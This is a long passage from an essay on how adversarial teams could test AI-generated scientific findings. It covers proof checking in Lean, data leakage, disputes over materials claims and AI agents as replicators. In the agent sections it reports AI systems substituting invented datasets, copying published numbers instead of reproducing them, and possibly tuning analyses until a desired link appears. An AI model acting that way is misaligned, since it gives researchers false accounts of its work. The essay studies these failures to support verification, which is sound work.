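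Trials of this method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) asked 24 people to assess explanations for a real explosion on an American battleship as new evidence arrived. The method reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 working intelligence analysts to tackle a problem with or without the method. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities for the problem. Those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. One plausible reason is that the table encourages analysts to count pieces of evidence without asking how strong each one is. These trials were small, but they are a good reason not to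 assume that a checklist will make an ordinary reviewer a good critic.

### Keeping score

Forecasting tournaments give critics a score, which the intelligence units lacked. Each forecaster writes down the probability that something will happen by a certain date. Team members then compare numbers, explain their reasoning, look for mistakes in each other's and revise their forecasts. When the date arrives, the organisers score everyone.

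The usual measure is the *Brier score*. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a critic gives the gene finding an 80% chance of replicating. Her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it replicates and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

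Averaging scores over many findings exposes critics who doubt everything. Suppose a team tests ten findings and six replicate. A critic who gave every finding a 10% chance gets an average score of 0.49, which is much worse than if he had said 50% each time. A critic who gave all ten a 60% chance gets 0.24. A third critic gave an 80% chance to six findings, of which five replicated, and a 30% chance to the other four, of which one replicated. She gets 0.16, despite misjudging two of the ten, because she could partly tell which findings would replicate.

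Unlike a bounty for every error found, the score also discourages exaggeration. If she thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and a worse score, 0.30, if she claims to be certain that it will replicate.

The best-known test of such methods is the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and others to work alone. In the first year the teams were 23% more accurate on average, according to *Superforecasting* (2015) by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner. So people can challenge one another without groupthink, at least when they know that someone will check their answers. But the questions were mostly about events within about a year, such as elections and conflicts, so the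 result may not apply to judging a proof or an experiment.

Scored forecasters can also disagree indefinitely when the answer is decades away. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics had excellent forecasting records. They discussed their disagreements at length and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

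Those participants were trying to understand each other, and a replication team couldn't count on an AI lab to do the same. An adversarial collaboration with a lab should therefore use only tests that the team can run soon. It can be worthwhile even if neither side changes its mind.

### What carries over to science?

Science has a large advantage over intelligence here, because many of its disputes can be settled. People still argue about what Soviet leaders intended in 1976, but a team can rerun an AI system's code in an afternoon, and a computer can check a formal proof. A critic who made twenty predictions a month about such checks would have a meaningful track record within a year. Researchers have already collected forecasts of which studies will replicate.

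The critics who make predictions shouldn't also run the tests, because they could improve their scores by running a sloppy experiment. The team should compare critics only on the same findings, because a critic who picks easy ones will look better than she is. Replications in bench laboratories take months and sometimes end without a clear answer, so the scores would mostly reflect quicker checks, such as whether code runs. A critic who predicts those well may not be good at predicting how cells will behave. Critics can also give opinions on originality or importance, but those questions may never have an agreed answer, and a good Brier score isn't proof that the opinions are right.

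Access would be the hardest feature of these red teams to copy. Team B saw the CIA's raw data because the president's advisers asked for it and the agency's director gave the order. The Israeli unit and the Red Cell see secret material because they belong to the organisations they criticise, so those organisations can also ignore them or keep their work secret. A replication team needs access like Team B's without belonging to the AI lab, and at present nobody can order a company to provide it.

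## How would a team test a machine-generated result, step by step?

An adversarial replication team needs a fixed procedure so that it tests a finding the same way whether it considers the finding exciting or ridiculous. Nobody seems to have taken an AI-generated finding through all the steps described here. SCORE and the Institute for Replication have used most of them on research done by people. The others are suggestions for handling problems that AI systems make worse, such as thousands of unreported attempts.

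### What the team asks for

The team first saves a copy of the producer's announcement, because companies can edit web pages. It then asks for the files. For the invented finding about the gene and the drug, it would want:

- the prompts people gave the AI system, including any hints along the way
- the complete logs, and the version of the model that produced them
- the code, and the versions of the software it ran on
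- the raw data as well as the cleaned data
- a record of every hypothesis and analysis the system tried, including those it abandoned
- the name of a person who understands the work and can answer questions

If people or robots ran experiments, the team also needs the lab protocol, the raw instrument output and some of the original samples.

The named person is there to take responsibility for the claim. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that authors understand their papers in detail and answer for the claims in them. It adds that neither formal proofs nor AI checks replace this responsibility.

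OpenAI disclosed some of this information about its Navier–Stokes search. It set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other problems. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write.

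A replication team would need the messages themselves, but the totals would help it check whether a producer had handed over everything. If the logs contained only 50 billion tokens, most of the record would be missing. A producer could still understate the total, so the team should compare it with bills or usage records from whoever supplied the computing power.

### From the announcement to a verdict

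An announcement usually makes several claims at once, and the team has to separate them before it can test them. The gene finding might contain four:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In the forty cell lines, the drug works better where the gene is more active | Run the code on a fresh download of the data | The correlation changes or disappears |
| Cancer type doesn't explain the link | Compare leukaemias only with leukaemias, and lung tumours only with lung tumours | There is no link within each type |
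| The gene changes how well the drug works | Switch the gene off in fresh cells and add the drug | The drug kills as many cells as before |
| Measuring the gene would help doctors choose a treatment | Measure it in patients before they take the drug | It doesn't predict who gets better |

The company's press release might be about the fourth claim even though the company's evidence is relevant only to the first. If a team can't afford a study of patients, it should say that it didn't test the fourth claim, even if the other three pass.

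The team then writes its attack plan, gets comments from the producer and outside reviewers, and registers the plan before running any tests. The team will think of further attacks while reading the logs, and should try them but label them as unplanned. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of making a sound claim look wrong. A team that tries twenty independent attacks on a sound claim has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If it reports only the attack that seemed to work, readers can't tell that it tried the others.

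The team first tries to reproduce the result by rerunning the saved code on data it has downloaded itself, which takes little effort. Putting the same question to the AI system again is a different test, because the system may take a different route and reach a different answer. If this gene comes up in only one of ten runs, the team has reason to suspect luck, although a good idea may also be hard to find.

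The team then runs the robustness checks, followed by the new experiment. If it discovers at the first stage that the data don't exist, it can stop and publish. But SCORE's results suggest that it should carry on even if the code runs perfectly.

The team then sends the producer the draft report and sets a deadline for a reply. It corrects any mistakes the producer points out and publishes the report with the reply, giving a separate verdict on each claim: supported, refuted, inconclusive or untested. The team should publish even if the producer withdraws the finding partway through. Otherwise a producer could avoid a bad report by retracting any finding that looked likely to fail.

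### Why the failed attempts matter

Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 hypotheses and all of them are false. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look statistically significant by chance. A company that published those 50 without mentioning the other 950 would appear to have made 50 discoveries, and rerunning its code on the same data would reproduce every one exactly.

In a more realistic case, ten of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The system will find about eight of the true ones, along with about 50 flukes from the 990 false ones, so roughly 86% of its positive results will be wrong. If a team repeats all 58 tests on new data with the same quality of test, about six real effects and two or three flukes will pass. One round of replication removes most of the false results, but the team would have much less work if it knew about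 the 1,000 attempts beforehand and started with the strongest results.

The team can also set a stricter threshold by dividing the usual 5% by the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts, a result then passes only if chance alone would produce one that extreme no more than once in 20,000 tests. This keeps the chance of even one fluke among the 1,000 below about 5%, but it also rejects many small, real effects. The rule works well for deciding what a company may announce as established, but it is too strict for deciding which ideas deserve an experiment.

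Attempts are hard to count. If a system analyses one hypothesis in 1,000 slightly different ways, the results will tend to be correlated, so they don't amount to 1,000 independent attempts. Some attempts never reach a statistical test because an agent glances at a graph and tries something else. The team therefore needs the logs rather than a single count from the producer.

In mathematics, failed attempts matter mainly for judging the system's ability, which looks greater when only successes are reported. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." They therefore gave five AI models the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved about 3% of them, and the other models solved none.

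### Checking a proof

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a formal proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements that mathematicians accept without proof). If the kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

Lean's ordinary check assumes that the proof's author is honest. Its editor shows blue ticks next to a proved theorem even if the theorem depends on another whose proof is unfinished. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and describes a stricter check for high-risk cases, using a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, confirms that it proves exactly that statement,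 and rechecks every step with the kernel. It can also use a second, independently written checker. This is worth doing because a bug in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look valid, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

People still have to confirm that the axioms are acceptable. Lean's standard logic uses three axioms. An AI system could add a fourth stating that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and then "prove" this famous conjecture in one line. This trick is easy to catch because Lean users can print the axioms that a proof depends on, and Comparator rejects any that the team hasn't permitted.

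It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Lean's whole numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Lean will therefore accept that two different numbers can have a difference of zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, any property holds for every even prime number greater than 2, because there are none.

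These mistakes happen with real problems. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 that relied on an error in the formal statement. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether Aristotle's proof of a different Erdős problem was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about these problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Aristotle had solved one version of the problem, but a version from a 1996 paper remained open.

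Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 asks about the density of sets of numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers a set contains. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. No program can decide which definition Erdős had in mind. For their benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that software had translated into Lean.

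A team checking the Navier–Stokes result would also need a specialist. Outsiders can repeat the mechanical part of the check by following the instructions for running Comparator in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the formal proof. The specialist would then compare the formal definitions of a smooth solution and of bounded energy with the Clay Institute's wording. She should also notice that the theorem concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The official problem allows such a force, but the theorem doesn't establish that a fluid without one can break down in the same way.

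Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked Astra to put the argument into Lean, but it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of the theorem. The successful Lean check therefore provided no support for the argument they had given it.

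OpenAI's written proof of the Navier–Stokes result also differs from its formal proof in Lean. To control a function, one step in the written proof requires information about four additional derivatives, while the closest step in the Lean proof requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to reuse one of its intermediate results can't assume that Lean has checked it.

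They also argue that no computer program can reliably resolve all the ambiguities in mathematical writing. Their argument concerns programs that would have to handle every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one paper with one formal proof. That comparison takes a long time, and they found it delicate even for a few pages. A team could reasonably verify the theorem first and compare the two versions in full only if people plan to build on the written argument. The team should report whether it only verified the theorem or also made the full comparison.

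### Checking an analysis of data

There is no equivalent of Lean's kernel for a claim about cell lines, so the team has to look for particular kinds of mistake.

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test data gets into the training of a model, making the model seem to predict better than it does. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulated 50 samples in two equal groups, each with 5,000 measurements that were pure noise, so any model's true error rate was 50%. They first picked the 100 measurements that best distinguished the groups across all 50 samples, and only then split the samples to train and test a model. The model appeared to be wrong just 3% of the time, because the test samples had helped to choose the measurements.

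An AI system that searches twenty thousand genes could easily choose them using the same cell lines it later tests them on, a mistake called leakage. To detect it, the team sets aside some cell lines before choosing any genes and repeats the whole analysis on the rest. It also checks for related samples, such as two cell lines from the same patient, and keeps them on the same side of the split. In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled evidence of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In studies that predicted civil wars, complicated models no longer outperformed much older methods once the errors were corrected. People wrote those papers, but AI systems can now repeat the same mistake far more often.

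Selective reporting is easier to detect when the team has the logs. Suppose the AI system could have measured the gene's activity in three ways, chosen among four cut-offs for "dying readily" and left out cell lines according to five different rules. That makes 60 possible analyses. If there were no real link, about three of them would be significant on average, and the paper might describe only one. The team can run all 60 and publish the full range of results, but it shouldn't give them equal weight, because some of the choices will be silly.

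Invented values need different tests. Nihar Shah's group caught AI systems substituting made-up datasets for real ones. A system might do this innocently, such as to keep a script running when a download fails. As a quick check, the team can delete the data file and run the code again. If the same result appears, it didn't come from that file. The team can also compare the producer's dataset with the public archive value by value, and search the code for commands that generate random numbers. Such commands have many legitimate uses, so the team must read what each one does before drawing a conclusion.

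When the raw data are missing, a team can sometimes check the reported numbers with arithmetic. If 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The psychologists Nick Brown and James Heathers developed this test to find errors in published papers. A failed test could mean a typing mistake or invented data, and a careful forger would pass.

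### Checking an experiment

Two materials-science papers from November 2023 show what specialists can find when they examine an AI system's experimental claims. In the first, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its AI system for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be good candidates for synthesis. In the second, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that the A-Lab, where AI software directed robots to mix and heat powders, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days.

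Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds looked like minor variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the structures "materials" before anyone had shown they were useful. Most of this criticism concerned the advertised claim rather than the predictions of stability, which could be correct even if the crystals were of no interest.

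Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reexamined all of the A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that it hadn't discovered any new materials. They could do this without making any compounds because the Berkeley group had published its X-ray measurements. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the A-Lab's software had compared these patterns with those of the compounds it was trying to make. Palgrave and Schoop's group thought many of the matches were poor.

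The most common problem was that the prediction software assumed an ordered crystal, in which two metals, such as iron and titanium, alternate like the squares of a chessboard. In a real powder, the two metals often occupy these positions at random, and chemists may have known the random version for decades. The two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns. The critics estimated that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

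Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had. His reply is a fair defence of the robots, which did mix and heat powders for 17 days, but it does little to support the claim that the compounds were new.

A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft reported that its MatterGen system had designed a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which a laboratory then made. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was the same as a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that the earlier compound was in MatterGen's training data. Investors have become more enthusiastic. Periodic Labs, a company that combines AI with automated laboratories, raised $300 million in 2025. One of its co-founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk,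 helped to lead the GNoME project.

A replication team facing such a claim would start with a random sample of the compounds, since the examples the producer highlights are probably its best. A crystallographer who hadn't seen the software's conclusions would analyse the raw X-ray data, and somebody else would search the literature for disordered versions of the compounds. The team would then ask for leftover powder and examine it by a second method, such as electron microscopy. It would pay another laboratory to make the compound again last, because if the powder had been misidentified, a perfect replication would only produce more of it.

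Agreement with a prediction can be misleading. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of Walter Adams, an astronomer who announced in the 1920s that he had confirmed an effect predicted by Einstein's theory of relativity. Both his measurements and the assumptions behind them were flawed, although the effect is real. Software given the expected compound may be similarly biased toward finding it, so the crystallographer should work without that information.

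### Estimating what everyone missed

A team can estimate how many faults it has missed in a finding by splitting into two groups that examine the same material separately and compare notes only after both have finished. If both groups found mostly the same faults, there are probably few left to find. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

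Suppose the first group finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of the faults are on both lists. The second group found 6 of the first group's 12, which suggests that it catches about half of all faults. If its 10 faults are half of the total, there are 20 altogether:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the groups found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

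The calculation assumes that a fault found by one group is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the second. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone, and groups that use the same AI checker, or learned statistics from the same professor, will tend to find the same faults and overlook the same ones. Suppose there are 20 faults and the groups again find 12 and 10, but now 9 are on both lists. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. The groups have found 13 different faults between them, so they would conclude that they had found nearly everything, when they had missed seven.

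Faults that neither group is able to find don't affect the estimate. If nobody in either group knows that two metals can share positions in a crystal, the estimate will be the same whether the paper contains one fault of that kind or thirty. So the groups should differ as much as possible in their tools, training and previous employers, and readers should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

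The estimate can also be too high. If one group concentrates on the code and the other on the chemistry, they will find few of the same faults even if both are thorough. False alarms also raise the estimate. If two of the faults that only the first group reported turn out not to be faults, along with two that only the second group reported, the corrected estimate is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 rather than 20. The team should therefore settle the disputed faults with the producer before calculating anything. It should also count serious faults separately, because one undiscovered case of leakage makes a paper unsafe to rely on, while four undiscovered typing errors may not.

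## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI agents can take over much of a replication team's routine work, such as rerunning code and comparing the output with the published numbers. They are less reliable at identifying what is wrong with an analysis, and an agent built on the producer's model may overlook the same faults. The best experiment comparing people with AI at this work used models from 2024. Most newer trials measure only whether an agent can confirm a result that is probably right.

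### The Institute for Replication's experiment

Between February and November 2024, the Institute for Replication held seven one-day events at which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, checked published social-science papers (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*). The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams gave the paper, code and data to ChatGPT and followed its guidance. The organisers asked the AI-led teams not to read the material themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks.

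| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams using ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over teams without it. They found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could in theory affect the paper's claim. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't explain it. People may search less carefully once a chatbot has given them a list of suspected problems.

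The organisers chose papers with coding errors that they knew about but hadn't made public. The average team missed about 85% of these errors, and the paper's estimates imply that even the human-only teams missed nearly 80%. Teams had only seven hours with an unfamiliar paper, and participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did.

Teams also reported an average of about 0.7 errors that weren't real, with no clear difference between the three conditions. But the AI-led teams found far fewer real errors. If teams had the same average number of false alarms in all three conditions, false alarms would make up about 43% of the errors that AI-led teams reported, compared with 20% for human-only teams.

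These results apply to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the ChatGPT models the teams used, and to an awkward way of working. ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python, while the teams worked in Stata or R, so people often had to copy code and error messages back and forth. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do.

### Agents that run the code themselves

A modern coding agent can, on its own, install software, run an analysis, read the error messages and try again. K-Dense, a company that sells AI tools to scientists, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78% of the papers in a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues, while earlier agents rarely exceeded 40% on comparable work. Those agents had the original authors' code.

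Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild part of the work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it fixed in advance which number the agent had to recover, how close it had to come and how much computing it could use. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model, and on 27% when it had to train the model itself. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%.

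The agents rarely ran out of computing power, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers along the way. A careful person would catch this early, and better training may well fix it. Salunkhe and colleagues tested no agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models would probably have done better.

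AI agents sometimes fail to replicate a finding because the paper describes its methods too vaguely. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and methods descriptions from social-science papers, but not the code, and traced failures both to the agents and to descriptions that left out necessary details. A failed replication alone therefore can't show that a paper is wrong.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv organized a much larger effort, inviting volunteers with coding agents to check every paper accepted at the ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 12% (266 papers) reproduced fully. In 23% of the papers, at least one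 claim was false or in dispute.

SCORE took about seven years to check far fewer papers, although many of its checks required new participants. The ICML agents also found real problems, including a flawed theorem, a paper whose code didn't match its mathematics, and counterexamples that appeared only in longer experiments than the authors had run.

In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, independent participants reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the test was too small. Hugging Face offered early participants $20 of computing credit each, enough for only a few hours on a powerful chip. Participants also chose their own papers, so the percentages may not hold for the conference as a whole.

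A team can reduce such conflicts by deciding what the agent must test and what will count as success, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* reports twelve runs on four papers in which the agents made these decisions themselves and matched all 158 of their targets. But in repeated runs on the same paper, the agents divided it into different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence, so a perfect score didn't always mean the same thing.

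### Agents that expect the paper to be right

Most of these tests reward an agent for reproducing the published answer. This is a poor way to prepare an adversarial checker, which must be just as ready to conclude the answer is wrong.

*Replica*, released in August 2026, is a set of 310 tasks. Each task removes one figure from a well-known paper and gives an agent an hour and part of one graphics chip to recreate it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used 242 of the tasks to train an agent called Faraday, which can hand coding work to GPT-5.5. On the remaining tasks, which came from papers applying AI to science, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

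The scoring rewards sound methods and honest conduct, but it also rewards a figure that resembles the original and supports the paper's claim. This is reasonable for famous papers, most of which are presumably right, but an agent trained only on them gets little practice at recognising false claims. If the agent's first attempt to replicate the invented finding about the gene and the drug showed no link, its training might lead it to keep adjusting the analysis until a link appeared.

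Agents can also copy numbers from a paper instead of reproducing them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) recounts that agents in SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test on social-science papers, sometimes did this when missing files made a real reproduction impossible. A team should therefore hide the expected answer from the agent whenever the task allows it, and trace every reported number to the run that produced it.

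A better test would mix sound papers with an equal number known to be wrong and score the agent on telling them apart. An agent that confirmed every paper would then get half the answers right, no better than chance.

### How often are the alarms false?

AI systems can be excellent at noticing inconsistencies. The chemist Sebastian Pios was using a model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept differing from the values in a reference database that goes back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong, but the original literature showed that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*.

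*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count of mistakes. Its checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective errors in formulas, calculations and figures, and found an average of 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. That rate is acceptable for a list that someone will check, but far too high for a public accusation. Many mistakes of this kind, such as a mislabelled axis, also leave a paper's conclusion intact.

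AI systems had much more trouble finding errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models from 2025 on 83 published papers containing 91 such errors. No model found more than about 21% of them, and at most 6% of the faults that a model reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed, so the share of false alarms could be lower than 94%. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

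Nobody seems to have published a clean false-alarm rate for a 2026 model, meaning the share of sound findings that the model wrongly reports as faulty. The ICML project's organisers rechecked every alleged refutation and found that some were mistaken. In one case, the agent had claimed that a paper's result was wrong after comparing running times in different units, and the organisers withdrew the claim.

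Dong and colleagues report more useful numbers from a smaller conference, where an agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers before publication. It failed to reproduce 85 of them. In 68 of those cases, it judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would take too long. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to the authors, covering the other 17 failures and three results that had run successfully. After the authors sent explanations, files or new code, the reviewers closed all 20 requests, although some of the results remained unconfirmed.

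A team that treated every failed run as a fault would have raised four unjustified complaints for each reasonable one. The agent avoided this partly by reading a form in which authors explained what their code could and couldn't reproduce. Honest authors can save time this way, but an AI lab could use the form to explain away a real problem. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which another AI reviewer gave more favourable assessments when someone rewrote the authors' explanations and left the manuscripts unchanged. An adversarial team should have its agents examine the finding first without the producer's explanations and then with them. A person can then review every objection that disappeared the second time.

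### The Replication Engine

Brodeur and Barbarioli want to build automated checking into scientific publishing. When an author uploads a paper to a journal, one AI agent would extract the main results and another would run the code. A third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would try reasonable alternative analyses. Each part of the paper's analysis would get a green badge if the results matched, amber for small differences, or red for an error or gap serious enough to block publication. The system would do reproduction and robustness checks but wouldn't run new experiments.

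They propose that the US National Science Foundation fund a three-year, $10 million pilot that would check 2,500 papers in the first year and reach 15,000 by the end of the third. They argue that scientists publish about three million papers a year, far more than specialists could check by hand, and that checks usually come years after people have started relying on the results. An engine could check a paper before publication, while the authors still have the files and remember what they did.

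This argument is strong for routine checks. A quarter of the studies that the Institute for Replication examined contained coding errors, and most papers get no check of their code, so even an unreliable agent would find mistakes that currently go unnoticed. The savings are less certain. The pilot would cost about $667 per paper. For checks done by people, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite estimates of $365 for reproducing a study at leading economics journals and $750 for handling one at the American Economic Association. The engine would do more than those checks, and its cost per paper should fall once it is built, but that cost has to fall a lot before money stops being the constraint.

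The badges could also cause problems. Suppose that 10% of the first 2,500 papers contain a blocking error, and that the engine catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound papers. It would give red badges to 200 faulty papers and 225 sound ones, and pass 50 faulty papers. Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that federal agencies require badges for new and extended grants from the third year, so a scientist could lose her funding because of a false alarm. They suggest volunteer graduate students for quality control, who in this example would have to review 425 red badges in the first year.

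Producers of AI-generated findings could exploit the engine more easily than human authors. A company could generate many versions of an analysis and submit them until one passed, so the engine should publish the number of attempts along with the badge. A company can also skip journals altogether, as OpenAI did when it posted its 722 manuscripts on GitHub. So a replication team would need to run the engine on announcements that nobody had submitted.

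### When the checker shares the producer's mistakes

Suppose an AI system missed the leukaemia problem in the gene finding because it didn't consider that cancer type could explain the link. A second agent based on the same model might not consider it either. The report would then say that two AI systems had examined the finding and found nothing wrong, which would be more reassuring than it should be.

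The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Take two checkers that each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

where *r* is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the two together miss 0.04 + 0.096 = 13.6%.

In a finding with 100 faults, the first checker would miss 20. An unrelated second checker would catch 16 of those, while the related one would catch about six. The same applies when the producer is the first checker. If an AI lab has its own model review the finding and fixes every fault the model catches, only the faults the model missed remain. A related checker would then miss 68% of them, compared with 20% for an unrelated checker.

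Comparing the two lists of faults wouldn't reveal the problem, because the fish-counting method underestimates the number of missed faults when checkers overlook the same ones. For the related pair, the estimate would be about one missed fault, when they had missed nearly 14.

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, though mostly on exam-style questions. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some of the overlap arises because certain wrong answers are tempting, to people as well as models. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came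 from different companies. Checking findings with a rival company's model should therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which the share of AI-written papers that an AI judge considered comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model did the judging. In another project they describe, automated reviewers accepted 10 of 45 manuscripts written by AI research systems. Human reviewers of those ten reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The automated reviewers may have accepted them because they share the mistakes of the AI systems that wrote the manuscripts, or because they checked poorly. Either would be a good reason not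 to let AI systems approve one another's work.

Some of the trials described above have a version of this problem. Faraday uses GPT-5.5 to write code, and GPT-5.5 also judges the results. Falck and colleagues reduced the risk by paying 20 people with doctoral training to rank the agents' work, and the rankings favoured Faraday in cases where the judge had preferred it. Salunkhe and colleagues used a model from Anthropic to grade agents built on other companies' models, and had people grade the same runs without seeing its scores. The model and the people agreed fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). If the model was too lenient as often as it was too strict, people would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed.

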